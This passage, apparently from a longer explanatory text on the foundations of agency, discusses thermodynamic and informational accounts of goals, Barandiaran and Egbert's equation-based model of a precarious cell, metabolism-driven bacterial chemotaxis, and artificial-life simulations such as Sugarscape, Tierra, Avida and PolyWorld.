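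The bound can't serve as a theory of agency for two further reasons. First, as Saakian and Qian (2016) point out in *Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III*, an organism gives off heat by staying alive, even when it isn't replicating. Second, England's calculation needs somebody to decide which arrangements of atoms count as one bacterium and which as two. England imagines showing every arrangement to a microbiologist, who counts the bacteria. The physics then applies to whatever the microbiologist picked out, so it cannot be what makes the bacterium an individual.

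### Landauer's limit

An organism has to find its food as well as burn it, and finding it takes information. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer identified a minimum energy cost for handling information. Erasing one bit at temperature $T$ releases at least

$$k_B T \ln 2$$

of heat, or about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. Before the erasure, the memory might hold a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it holds a 0 in either case. The memory has gone from two possible states to one, so its entropy has fallen, and the entropy of its surroundings must rise to compensate.

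Samengo illustrates the consequences with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a door between two chambers of gas. By letting molecules through in only one direction, it gathers all the gas on one side, apparently without using energy. Charles Bennett showed that the demon can record where each molecule is without using energy, provided it has blank memory to write on. Once the memory is full, it must erase old records to keep sorting, and erasing takes energy. Any agent with a finite memory that keeps responding to new events must also erase, so even its information processing needs a supply of free energy.

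Landauer's limit is very low. The free energy from one molecule of ATP would in principle be enough to erase 28 bits, and cells and computers use far more than the minimum. The limit also applies to every device that erases information, including a pocket calculator when someone clears the display. It connects computation to energy, but we can't use it to tell whether a computation serves the system or somebody else.

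### Information that keeps a system going

Kolchinsky and Wolpert tried to draw that distinction. Ordinary information theory measures how strongly two things are correlated, and ignores whether the correlation matters to either of them. They define semantic information as the part of the correlation that a system needs in order to go on existing. The method has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as the system and what as its surroundings, and how long to follow them.
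2. Choose a viability function $V$, a measure of how far the system still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, so viability falls as the system's possible states become more scattered.
3. Let the system run from its real starting conditions. Then run it again after scrambling the correlation between the system and its surroundings. The value of the information is the viability lost, $\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$.
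4. Scramble only part of the correlation, and find the smallest part that has to remain for viability to stay at its actual level. This is the semantic information.

Their worked example is a forager in a row of five positions. It starts at position 3, and the food is equally likely to be at any of the five. In the actual case, the forager knows where the food is and walks towards it. It eats as soon as it is within one position of the food, and dies if it goes too long without eating. Knowing the food's position amounts to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits of information.

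After complete scrambling, the forager still heads for a target, but the target has nothing to do with the food. It does fine if the food happens to be at 2, 3 or 4, because it can eat without moving. If the food is at 1 or 5, it may walk the wrong way and starve. The only thing it needs to know, then, is whether the food is far to the left, close by, or far to the right:

$$0.6\log_2\frac{1}{0.6} + 2\times 0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.2} \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

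The other 0.95 bits are correct information about the food, but they don't affect survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also modelled a forager that knows where the food is and walks away from it. Its information has negative value because it would live longer if it knew nothing. The method can therefore represent one kind of error, in which a system uses what it knows in a way that harms it.

A small amount of information can gain an agent a lot of energy. An agent might have time to visit only one of two places, one of which has a hamburger containing a million joules. Knowing the right place takes one bit, which requires at least about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. Without that bit, the agent gets half a million joules less on average.

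The method also distinguishes agents from dissipative structures, which measures of heat alone could not do. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine moving hurricanes to other stretches of sea that are equally warm, with equally cool air above. After an hour the hurricanes are doing as well as before. But if we move birds that have hidden food for the winter to different forests, many will starve, because their memories of the hiding places no longer match where food is. By this test, Ashby's anti-aircraft gun is like the hurricanes. It has detailed information about its target, but scrambling that information makes it miss without damaging it, unless the target shoots back.

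Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager with a store of fuel, moving in two dimensions. It detects food within a distance $R$ and collects any food within a shorter distance $r$. The researchers made its sense of direction less and less accurate, running 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of noise. The forager's average lifetime hardly changed until the noise passed a critical level

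$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{R}$$

and then dropped steeply. Here $\eta$ runs from 0 for perfect aim to 1 for a random direction. If the forager can reach half as far as it can sense, for example, errors of up to 30 degrees to either side do almost no harm, because it still passes close enough to pick up the food. The critical level does not depend on how fast the forager burns fuel. The amount of food does matter to the value of information, though. Where food is plentiful enough for the forager's speed, it becomes practically immortal even with random aim, and its energy budget is no longer a binding constraint.

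The second step remains a difficulty because the scientist chooses the viability function, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit. They hope that future work might derive it from the system's own dynamics. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as defined from within the system, but they too had to choose to measure it by average lifetime. Negative entropy is an odd measure of viability because a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so turning one into the other need not register as a loss.

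Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that viability is less arbitrary than an ordinary goal, because a system must exist to achieve almost anything else. That is a good reason to measure survival, but it makes survival an instrumental goal and doesn't show that the system has survival as a goal of its own.

The method also fails to distinguish intrinsic norms from derived ones, because semantic information measures how much a system's survival depends on the information it has, whatever the reason. We could apply the method to Masumori and Ikegami's forager by giving the language model a false description of where the food is. The forager would presumably starve sooner, so its information about food would count as semantic. But it starves only because of a rule that Masumori and Ikegami wrote, so the norm is derived.

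### The other free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is also about systems that persist, but its "free energy" is a different quantity. Suppose that a system receives sensory input $b$ from hidden causes $x$ in the world, and that $q(x)$ is its current guess about those causes. Its variational free energy is

$$F_{\text{var}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid b)\big] - \ln p(b)$$

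The first term measures how far the guess is from the best guess that the system's model $p$ allows, and is never negative. The second measures how surprising the input is, and is larger when the input is less probable under $p$. $F_{\text{var}}$ is therefore an upper limit on that surprise. A system can reduce $F_{\text{var}}$ by improving its guesses, or by acting to make its input more probable under $p$.

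Thermodynamic free energy is an amount of energy that can do work, whereas variational free energy is an amount of information. A charged battery has plenty of thermodynamic free energy but makes no guesses, and we could not work out how much electricity a language model uses from its variational free energy. Landauer's limit connects the two only loosely, by setting the minimum energy needed to erase information when revising a guess.

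According to the free energy principle, we can describe anything that stays distinct from its surroundings as if it were keeping variational free energy low. In *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems*, Albarracin and Sakthivadivel (2025) present the principle as one about existence and identity. They add that a system maintains its identity by constantly reconfiguring a model of itself, which takes energy.

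Critics of the free-energy principle often ask why an animal doesn't sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Defenders reply that the animal's model includes an expectation of being fed, so starving in the dark would be very surprising. This is a fair reply, but it assumes the goal is already in the model. We still have to explain why the model contains that expectation, and whether it comes from the animal's own organisation, natural selection or a programmer, because the principle is compatible with all three.

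### What Deacon's autogen adds

The anthropologist and neuroscientist Terrence Deacon thinks a system can have a goal only if it interferes with the tendencies that would otherwise run it down. His model is the autogen, a hypothetical molecular system that combines two processes. In the first, molecules speed up one another's formation. Left alone, this process uses up its ingredients while its products drift apart. In the second, molecules fit together into a closed shell, like a virus's outer coat, until no loose ones remain.

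Now suppose that the first process makes the shell molecules as a by-product. Shells then form where the catalysts are most concentrated and trap some of them before they drift apart. If a shell breaks open near fresh ingredients, the first process restarts and produces the material for a new shell. Each process keeps the other from running to completion. Together they restore the arrangement they both depend on, so an autogen does for itself part of what the experimenters did for the bead tree.

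But the autogen does very little else. When intact, it is inert, rather like a spore, and its only response to damage is to re-form. The bead tree, which depends on the experimenters' power supply, has a much wider range of behaviour. Deacon explains the autogen's useful constraints by arguing that molecular systems which happened to have them lasted longer and became more common. This explanation by selection doesn't show that an autogen now does anything because the result is good for it.

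The autopoietic account has the opposite weakness, since a state can be bad for a self-producing system even if the system can't detect it. For example, a lethal dose of radiation is as bad for us as starvation, but we can't feel it.

A system that combined the strengths of all three models could follow a simpler signal that usually goes with viability, instead of sensing its own viability directly. A bacterium does this when it swims towards higher concentrations of sugar. But the swimming serves a goal of the bacterium's own only if the processes that keep the bacterium alive also control how it responds to the sugar. Otherwise, the match between what it follows and what it needs is due to luck or somebody else's design. Measurements of energy and entropy cannot show whether a system has this kind of control, because two systems could use the same free energy and follow the same gradient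 even if only one of them had it.

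## How can a simulated metabolism define success and steer behaviour?

A real metabolism involves hundreds of chemicals, so it is hard to check whether the reactions that keep a bacterium alive also control where it swims. A programmer can simulate a metabolism with two or three chemicals and choose whether it affects swimming. Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Ezequiel Di Paolo published several models of this kind from 2010 onwards. Some concern how a metabolism could set a standard of success, and others how it could steer a cell towards meeting one.

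### A cell in one equation

Barandiaran and Egbert worked out a standard of success for the simple cell described earlier, in which two units of autocatalyst and one of food yield three of autocatalyst. The reaction also runs backwards, and the autocatalyst decays into waste. If $A$ is the concentration of autocatalyst and $F$ the concentration of food, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\frac{k_b A^3}{6} + \frac{k_f F A^2}{2} - k_d A$$

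The first term is the loss from the backward reaction, the second is the gain from the forward reaction, and the third is decay. Barandiaran and Egbert set $k_b = 0.45$ and $k_f = k_d = 1$, in arbitrary units.

Suppose that the food stays at $F = 1.4$. Putting in the numbers and taking out a factor of $A$ gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\,(-0.075A^2 + 0.7A - 1)$$

The cell is in equilibrium when this is zero. One solution is $A = 0$, and the quadratic formula gives the others:

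$$A = \frac{0.7 \pm \sqrt{0.49 - 0.3}}{0.15} \approx 1.76 \ \text{ or } \ 7.57$$

We can test one value of $A$ on each side of 1.76. At $A = 1.5$ the three terms are $-0.25$, $+1.58$ and $-1.5$, so $A$ falls at a rate of about 0.18. At $A = 2$ they are $-0.6$, $+2.8$ and $-2$, so $A$ rises at a rate of 0.2. The first cell shrinks to nothing and the second grows until $A$ reaches 7.57, although they have the same food and chemistry.

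A small cell fails because production is proportional to $A^2$ while decay is proportional to $A$. Halving the autocatalyst halves decay but cuts production to a quarter.

With too little food, even a large cell fails. For a general value of $F$, the number under the square root is $(F/2)^2 - 0.3$. If that is negative, the only equilibrium is $A = 0$. The cell can therefore persist only if

$$F \ge 2\sqrt{0.3} \approx 1.095$$

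### Viable, precarious and terminal

We can also turn the calculation round and ask how much food a cell of a given size needs to hold steady. Setting $dA/dt$ to zero and solving for $F$ gives

$$F = \frac{2}{A} + 0.15A$$

A cell with $A = 1.5$ needs a food level of 1.56, one with $A = 2$ needs 1.30, and one with $A = 4$ needs 1.10. A cell grows when it has more food than it needs.

Barandiaran and Egbert use these results to divide the possible combinations of $A$ and $F$ into regions. In the viable region, the cell will survive if the food stays at its present level, which requires $F$ to be above 1.095 and $A$ to be above the lower of the two nonzero equilibria. In the precarious region, the cell is alive but will die unless the food level changes. The cell with $A = 1.5$ and $F = 1.4$ is precarious, and so is one with $A = 6$ and $F = 1$, even though it is four times as large.

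Ashby set limits only on essential variables, but here, whether any value of $A$ is safe or dangerous depends on the value of $F$.

In the terminal region, the cell is alive but will die however the food changes. This region depends on Barandiaran and Egbert's assumption that food inside the cell can rise only so fast, perhaps because the membrane limits how much gets through. A cell that has shrunk too far therefore dies before the food can rise enough to save it. Under the equation alone, a large enough jump in food would rescue any cell with some autocatalyst left. For example, a cell with $A = 0.1$ would start growing again if $F$ rose above about 20.

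### How badly does the cell need food?

The regions still give only a few grades of success, so Barandiaran and Egbert define a continuous scale called the normative field. Its value at each precarious point is the smallest constant rate of increase in $F$ that would bring the cell into the viable region before it became terminal.

For example, if food for the cell at $A = 1.5$ and $F = 1.4$ rises by 0.10 per unit of time, the food it needs rises faster and the cell keeps shrinking. If the food rises by 0.15, it overtakes the need and the cell recovers. The normative field at this point is therefore between 0.10 and 0.15. It is larger for a smaller cell in equally poor surroundings, because the smaller cell has less time to recover.

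Di Paolo defined adaptivity as the ability to detect and reverse a dangerous tendency. His definition applied only when a system was "sufficiently close" to the limits of survival, and it didn't specify how close that was. The normative field replaces this phrase with a number, which gives a hungry cell a graded standard. The field is zero in the viable region, where the cell doesn't need anything to change, so a well-fed cell has no standard.

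On this account, behaviour follows the norm if its effect on the cell correlates positively with the normative field. In this model, that means moving a precarious cell towards more food. Barandiaran and Egbert tested the definition on simulated cells that swim in a two-dimensional world with food concentrated around one point. At every step, a cell compares, with some random error, the food around it with the food a moment earlier. It keeps going if the food seems to be increasing, and otherwise turns in a random direction.

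They followed three such cells. One started in the precarious region, headed for the food, turned away from it for a while, and then reached safety. It later left the viable region and came back. We can say this cell made two mistakes, even though it survived. Another cell first moved slightly the wrong way, then turned and swam towards the food. By then $A$ had fallen to about 2, and the cell swam too slowly to get far enough before it died.

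This distinction helps answer the complaint that a cell is wrong only if it dies, because a cell can behave wrongly and live, or behave correctly and die. Barandiaran and Egbert make the second case exact by giving the cell a perfect sense of direction. They let the food fall off with distance $x$ from the centre as $F = 2e^{-x^2}$ and let the cell move straight inwards at a speed of $0.1x$. The precarious starting points from which the cell now reaches safety make up what they call the adaptive region, and those from which it still dies make up the futile region. A cell that starts with $A = 1$ is always in the futile region and dies despite swimming in the right direction, because even at the centre it would need $A$ to be about 1.1.

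### Who drew the boundary?

In most earlier models of adaptive behaviour, the modeller chose the limits an agent had to stay within, such as ranges for food and water, and the research concerned how the agent could do so. Such limits, like Masumori and Ikegami's rule about zero energy, set only derived norms.

In Barandiaran and Egbert's program, nobody enters the values 1.76 or 1.095. They follow from the reactions. The general formula for the lowest food concentration at which the cell can persist is

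$$F^{*} = \frac{2}{k_f}\sqrt{\frac{2k_b k_d}{3}}$$

If we make the autocatalyst decay twice as fast, the survival threshold $F^{*}$ rises from 1.095 to 1.55. A cell at $F = 1.4$ that would have flourished before now dies, however large it is. We could not keep the old threshold without undoing the change to the chemistry.

The modeller still has a great deal of indirect control, because the choice of reaction determines whether the cell has a point of no return. Barandiaran and Egbert chose a reaction that needs two units of autocatalyst because it gives the cell two stable states, one alive and one dead. If one unit were enough, so that $A + F$ made $2A$, production and decay would both be proportional to $A$ in a small cell. A trace of autocatalyst would then grow back wherever there was enough food, and no cell would be too small to recover.

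The programmer's choice of constants matters little if the model is meant to explain how chemistry can set a norm. Someone who models the solar system also has to choose the masses of the planets, and the model can still explain how the orbits depend on them. But the choice is a serious objection to the claim that the simulated cell itself has intrinsic norms, because nobody chose the reaction rates in a living cell, while the programmer could have chosen a different chemistry as easily as a different cutoff.

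Barandiaran and Egbert's decision to let $A$ stand for an organism is harder to defend, because the equation would describe a flask of reacting chemicals equally well. In a flask, $A$ falling to zero would mean only that a reagent had run out, not that something had died. They concede that a single self-feeding reaction arguably doesn't make something an individual, and that a cell driven entirely by the food around it may not be the source of its own interactions. The model therefore illustrates only the normativity condition of the 2009 definition of agency, and the cell may fail the other two.

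The normative field describes what would happen to the cell under various conditions, so it cannot move it. The cell swims by a mechanism that responds to $F$ but not to $A$, so a starving cell and a full one in the same place would behave identically. The swimming usually benefits the cell because more food is always better in this model, and Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that a system can follow a norm "blindly" in this way.

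### Do real bacteria steer by metabolism?

*E. coli* moves towards or away from chemicals, a behaviour called chemotaxis, by alternating between running and tumbling. It runs in a roughly straight line when its flagella rotate anticlockwise, and tumbles when they rotate clockwise, ending up facing a random direction. It tends to keep running while an attractant is increasing and to tumble otherwise, so over time it gets closer to the source.

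In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise, and does not swim towards others that it metabolises extensively. He concluded that attraction depends on how a chemical affects the bacterium's sensors, not on whether it can use the chemical. If that is right, real bacteria are like Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated swimmers, and natural selection makes their responses useful.

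Other findings don't fit this picture. *Azospirillum brasilense*, a soil bacterium, isn't attracted to chemicals that resemble its foods but that it can't metabolise. If researchers block its metabolism of one food, it stops swimming towards that food but still swims towards others. Even the evidence from *E. coli* is in doubt. Adler listed glycerol as a food that doesn't attract it, but a later group saw it swim towards glycerol at similar concentrations.

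All these experiments change what a chemical does for an organism and then check whether the organism's behaviour changes too. *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* recommends this as a general test. A mutant that keeps swimming towards a food it can no longer digest cannot be steering by its metabolism. The test suits simulated agents especially well, because a programmer can change an agent's needs without altering anything else.

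### Six experiments with a metabolic rudder

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated a bacterium that would pass this test. It takes in an energy source and a raw material, and a catalyst inside it uses the energy to turn the material into more catalyst. The catalyst also decays. The bacterium has no sensors, and its chance of tumbling at any moment is proportional to the amount of catalyst it contains.

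Where food is plentiful, the catalyst builds up and the bacterium tumbles so often that it stays almost where it is. Where food is scarce, the catalyst runs down, so the bacterium tumbles less and wanders off. It moves at random, without working out which direction is better, and stays where its metabolism is running well.

Some real bacteria use this strategy. In an earlier simulation of evolving bacteria, Goldstein and Soyer found that the strategy evolved fairly easily, whereas climbing a gradient evolved only under special conditions.

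Egbert and colleagues put 100 of these bacteria in a square world, 200 units on each side, and ran six experiments.

1. With food concentrated around one point, the bacteria gathered there.
2. The researchers then spread a second kind of food evenly throughout the world, at half the peak concentration of the first. The bacteria stopped gathering, because they could already make enough catalyst wherever they happened to be.
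3. Two different foods lay in two corners, and bacteria collected in both. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that made one of the foods unusable. The bacteria left that corner and stayed in the other, although the useless food was still there in the same amount.
4. Food was equally plentiful everywhere until the researchers introduced a toxin that interferes with metabolism. The bacteria moved away from it, despite having no means of detecting toxins.
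5. Food on the right-hand side was useless without a second compound, which was available only in a strip on the left. Bacteria that had never reached the strip ignored the food. Those that had wandered into the strip and absorbed the compound gathered at the food when they later came across it.
6. The energy source increased along one side of the world, the raw material increased along the adjacent side, and there was also a patch of toxin. The bacteria did not collect where either ingredient was most concentrated. They collected where the combination of all three let the metabolism run well.

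The second result matches an observation in real bacteria, in which a supply of one usable chemical prevents attraction to others. It also distinguishes this model from one in which food always attracts, because we can predict what the simulated bacteria will do near a food only if we know whether they are short of it.

In the sixth experiment, the bacteria tolerated a shortage of one ingredient better than a shortage of the other, a preference nobody had programmed. Egbert and colleagues suggest two possible chemical causes. One ingredient may protect the catalyst from decay by binding to it, or the first step of the reaction may be a bottleneck that only one ingredient can relieve.

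They also describe a harder case that they did not simulate, in which two compounds are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. A bacterium that relied on separate sensors would have to evolve special machinery to approach the mixture and avoid the ingredients, but one that steered by its metabolism would do both automatically, even if none of its ancestors had ever met either compound.

There is some evidence for a similar mechanism in nature. *E. coli* can still perform a limited kind of chemotaxis after researchers remove most of its signalling machinery. Fumarate, a product of its metabolism, acts directly on the motor that turns the flagella, making tumbling more likely. Egbert and colleagues note that nobody had yet tested whether fumarate guides living bacteria in this way.

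### Does the movement require self-production?

Egbert and colleagues point out that the six experiments don't show that a self-producing metabolism explains the bacteria's behaviour, because "the autocatalysis is not strictly necessary to produce chemotactic behavior". A simple reaction that turned food into some product would generate much of the same movement, as long as the product decayed and controlled the tumbling. They kept the autocatalysis because they had set out to study metabolism, and a metabolism has to make more of its own catalysts.

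We could therefore get most of the six results from a device with nothing at stake. A toy boat could have a tank that leaks slowly and refills when the boat is near a tap. If a full tank makes the boat spin on the spot, the boat will tend to stay near taps. A particular tap will have no effect on it if water is plentiful everywhere, and it will leave a tap that someone has turned off. But the boat would still exist without the water. Its tank can be refilled as easily when empty as when half full, whereas a cell that has lost all its autocatalyst cannot make more.

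In these models, self-production helps explain why running low would be bad for the system, and a link between the internal level and the motor explains its movement. Evidence for this link supports the shaping claim but does not, by itself, support the grounding claim.

The experiments also have limits as evidence about energy. Swimming uses none of these bacteria's stored energy, whereas walking drains the store of Masumori and Ikegami's forager. The bacteria also don't use up the food around them. The researchers chose the chemical constants partly so that the model would "display the phenomena of interest". The experiments therefore show that a very simple metabolism can steer behaviour in these ways, but not how often it would do so with other constants, which Egbert and colleagues say needs study.

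### Is it better to sense food or hunger?

A disadvantage of steering by metabolism is that a cell detects its surroundings only after they have affected it. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared ways of regulating the food supply in a single model to see which kept a cell alive from the most starting conditions.

He used the same equation as Barandiaran and Egbert and added a second way for the cell to die. If $A$ reaches 8, the cell bursts. Without this rule, the best strategy would always be to get as much food as possible, which would have made the comparison pointless. At $A = 8$, the formula for a steady cell gives the new limit on food, $F = 2/8 + 0.15 \times 8 = 1.45$. A cell that stays in richer food than that eventually bursts, unless it starts out so small that it starves.

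The modeller chose the bursting point, but not the lower limit on food. Egbert acknowledges that death by overfeeding may be rare or absent in modern bacteria.

Each behaviour in the comparison is a rule for raising or lowering $F$ by at most 2 per unit of time. Egbert searched for the constants that made each rule work best. The table lists the rules and what his equations imply for a cell that starts small in rich surroundings, with $A = 1.5$ and $F = 2$.

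| What the cell responds to | Rule | What happens to the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Food | $dF/dt = 9.4\,(1.12 - F)$ | It starves |
| Its own size | $dF/dt = 10\,(4 - A)$ | It bursts |
| Its own growth | $dF/dt = -10\,(dA/dt)$ | It stops growing at about $A = 1.6$ and stays there |
| Growth when small, food when large | Roughly $3.0\,(0.29 - dA/dt)$ below $A = 2.65$, and $2.7\,(1.10 - F)$ above it | It grows to about $A = 4.1$ and stays there |

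The cell that responds only to food starts with enough food to grow, but its rule lowers $F$ to 1.12, where a cell needs $A$ to be nearly 3 to survive. It would have done better to stay in the rich food until it was larger and then move away. No single concentration of food is right for cells of every size, so a cell that ignores its own size will sometimes do the wrong thing.

The cell that responds to its own size makes the opposite error. It keeps increasing its food because it is small. By the time $A$ reaches the target of 4, $F$ has risen above 3 and the cell is growing very quickly. It then cuts its food as fast as it can, but bursts before the cut takes effect.

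Responding to growth avoids both deaths, because growth depends on size and food together. In Egbert's simulations, this rule kept cells alive from more starting points than either of the first two. However, the rule only counteracts change, so it will hold a dangerously small cell at its present size. The cell in the table balances where it neither grows nor shrinks. A run of small disturbances could carry it closer to death.

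The combined rule improves on this by aiming for a growth rate of 0.29 while the cell is small. It keeps raising the food until the cell grows, so the cell can't settle at its present size. Once the cell is large enough, the rule switches to holding the food near 1.10. The formula for a steady cell shows why the switch works. The food a cell needs falls from 2.15 at $A = 1$ to 1.30 at $A = 2$, so a small cell has to respond to its own condition. Between $A = 3$ and $A = 5$, it needs between about 1.10 and 1.15, so a large cell can safely follow a fixed target.

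Egbert tested the rules from 65,536 starting points. Cells using the combined rule survived from the most starting points, and cells using the rule based on size alone survived from fewer than those using the rule based on food alone. So a cell that senses its own condition is not automatically better at staying alive than one that senses only its surroundings. Egbert notes that this ranking could change with different chemical constants, but he expects the more general result to hold as long as growth depends nonlinearly on size and food and the cell can have too much food as well as too little.

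The comparison slightly favours the combined rule because it has six adjustable constants, while each of the others has two. But its advantage doesn't depend only on fine tuning, since the reason for the switch is visible in the chemistry. Egbert found a similar pattern when cells swim along a line on which food increases from one end to the other. Cells that sense only food all head for the same place, whether they are starving or full. Those using the combined rule go further towards the end with more food if they are small, and come back when they have grown. Egbert suggests starving or overfeeding real bacteria before putting them on a gradient, to see whether their movements depend on their condition in the same way.

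Sensing food directly has another advantage that the simulation doesn't include. A bacterium may encounter a trace of a chemical that is too weak to affect its metabolism but is a good sign of more food nearby. If it relied on its metabolism alone, it would miss the sign. It is therefore not surprising that *E. coli* and some other bacteria appear to use both direct sensing and signals from their metabolism.

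The origin of each of these rules needs a separate explanation. In the 2013 model, the chemistry determines what a cell of each size needs, but a search program chose the constants that make the cell's responses suit those needs. It scored each set of constants by how many cells survived and how far the cells ended up from the two ways of dying. In real bacteria, natural selection would have to fit the responses to the needs.

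### What metabolism changes about evolution

Selection may not have to shape behaviour as much if behaviour already depends on metabolism. Suppose a mutation lets a bacterium digest a compound its ancestors could not use. If the bacterium finds food with specialised sensors, it will swim past the compound as before, and the mutation will do it little good until another mutation provides a suitable sensor. If it steers by its metabolism, the first mutation is enough. The bacterium absorbs some of the compound, its metabolism speeds up, and it stays where it is.

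Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2012), in *Behavioral metabolution*, used a model of metabolism-based chemotaxis to study how metabolism and behaviour affect each other. In one simulation, adding a single reactant to a bacterium's metabolism improved its search strategy from wandering and stopping to climbing gradients. In another, a bacterium met a compound that opened up a new metabolic pathway, and the same reaction made it attracted to that compound. This attraction keeps the bacterium near the compound that the pathway needs, which makes the pathway more likely to become established.

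Egbert and colleagues argue that coupling behaviour to metabolism could help evolution in other ways. Bacteria that move around according to their needs encounter more varied surroundings, and so have more chances to find something useful. If two groups develop different metabolisms, they will tend to collect in different places, which may help them become separate species.

Egbert (2012), in *Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour*, describes the underlying strategy as continuing what you are doing if you are healthy and doing something else if you are not. He compares some of its effects to the Baldwin effect, in which an animal's ability to adjust during its lifetime keeps it alive in new conditions long enough for inherited adaptations to evolve. The strategy can also make a harmful mutation useful. For example, a bacterium that loses the ability to digest its usual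 food but gains the ability to digest another will starve if it stays beside the old food. If it steers by its metabolism, it will leave and may find the food it can now digest.

These models begin with metabolism already connected to movement, so they can't be used to estimate how often such a connection would evolve. *Modelling the prebiotic origins of regulation and agency in evolving protocell ecologies* gives some reason for caution about how readily regulation in general evolves. It simulated growing and dividing protocells (simple precursors of cells) whose supply of nutrients changed rapidly. In two of the three ecologies, the protocells evolved the ability to switch nutrients as the supply changed, though this ability usually came and went in bursts. In the third, they did not evolve it.

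Even when the connection exists, it can help evolution only with things that affect metabolism soon enough. A bacterium in the 2012 model can respond well to a compound that is new to its lineage, because its metabolism speeds up or slows down as soon as the compound is inside. But a poison that sped up its metabolism at first and killed it an hour later would attract it. To avoid that poison, its descendants would need an inherited response to some earlier sign of danger, and that response could evolve only through the deaths of bacteria that lacked it.

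## What evolves when simulated agents can starve?

Engineers who evolve programs usually score each candidate with a formula called a fitness function, then fill the next generation with altered copies of the best scorers. Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2025), in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments*, evolved 150 simulated foragers this way. An agent gained a point for good food, lost one for poison and lost a little at every step, and the 15 highest scorers became parents. Every trial lasted 100 steps however badly the agent did, so an agent with low energy scored poorly but could not die.

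Evolution can also run without scoring the agents. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, put 2,000 agents with random neural networks on a 100-by-100 grid. Each agent starts with 65 units of energy. It loses 0.1 per step and another 1 for every action, gains 20 from each plant it eats, and dies if its energy falls below zero. Once it has 85 units, it can produce a child, which gets a slightly altered copy of the parent's network.

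An agent must eat at least two plants before it can reproduce. One plant would bring its energy to exactly the required 85 (65 + 20), but eating uses some of that energy. Agents whose networks never lead them to eat die without reproducing, so networks that lead to eating become more common, even though the program neither rewards eating nor compares agents.

### Sugarscape

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built Sugarscape, a well-known world of this kind described in their book *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), to study how simple individual rules could produce features of whole societies. Agents live on a 50-by-50 grid with two hills of sugar. At each step, an agent looks along its row and column as far as it can see, moves to the free square with the most sugar, collects all of it, and burns a fixed amount. Agents differ in how far they see, from one to six squares, and in how much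 they burn, from one to four units. Sugar grows back gradually, and an agent that runs out dies.

In one version, agents can also have children if they are old enough, have a suitable neighbour, and hold at least as much sugar as they were born with. Each parent gives the child half of the sugar it started with. The child inherits its eyesight from one parent or the other, and its metabolic rate in the same way.

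Suppose two agents are each born with 50 units and collect 2 units per step on average. The first has a metabolic rate of 1 and the second a rate of 3. After 12 steps, about when agents become old enough to have children, the first has 62 units. It can give 25 to a child and will have the 50 it needs for another 13 steps later. The second has 38 units after 12 steps, which is too little for a child. It won't starve until step 50, but it has already lost its chance to have children.

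If both agents collected 4 units per step, both would accumulate sugar and could have children. The difference in metabolism matters most when sugar is scarce. In Epstein and Axtell's runs, average metabolic rate fell over the generations and average eyesight improved.

However, Epstein and Axtell wrote the rule that sends every agent to the richest square it can see, so the search for sugar did not evolve. Selection could change only the agents' bodies.

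### Tierra and Avida

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra around 1990 and let its organisms' behaviour evolve. The organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves within a shared block of memory. Ray treated processor time as their energy, because a program can copy itself only while the processor is running it. When the memory fills up, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, generally starting with the oldest. A program that copies itself slowly tends to be deleted before it has left many copies, though no program literally starves.

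Ray wrote an ancestor program 80 instructions long. Its descendants included parasites of 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' instead. Ray could also change how the system shared out processor time. If every program gets the same amount, short programs have an advantage because they have less to copy, and in one such run a self-copying program of 22 instructions evolved. Giving longer programs proportionally more time removes this advantage.

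Avida, a later system built on similar ideas, lets the experimenter reward organisms for particular tasks. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues gave programs extra processor time for performing logical operations on numbers, with larger bonuses for harder operations. The hardest, which checks whether two binary digits are equal, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only that operation, it evolved in none of 50 populations.

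In Avida, the researchers decided which operations earn organisms processor time. Their choice largely served as a fitness function, although nobody ranks the organisms.

### PolyWorld and the price of a child

In PolyWorld, the accounts cover brains as well as bodies. Yaeger, in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, describes a flat world whose larger runs held over 300 organisms, each with up to about 200 neurons. They see the world in colour and can eat, mate, fight, move, turn, adjust their field of view and light up part of their bodies. The energy an organism spends in one step is

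$$E = S\left(\sum_i k_i a_i + E_{\text{brain}} + E_{\text{fixed}}\right)$$

where $a_i$ is how strongly it performs behaviour $i$, $k_i$ is the price of that behaviour, and $S$ is the organism's strength. $E_{\text{brain}}$ rises with the number of neurons and connections. A strong organism does more damage in a fight but pays more for everything it does.

PolyWorld does have a written score, which rewards eating, mating, moving and living out a full lifespan. The program uses it only to restock a population that is dying out, until births alone can sustain it.

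"Indolent cannibals" evolved repeatedly. These organisms hardly went anywhere. They stayed near their parents and offspring, mated with them, fought them, and ate them when they died. They were most common in early versions of the simulation, where newborns received energy without their parents losing any, so each birth added food to the world. After Yaeger changed the rules so that a newborn's energy came only from its parents, the cannibals appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world.

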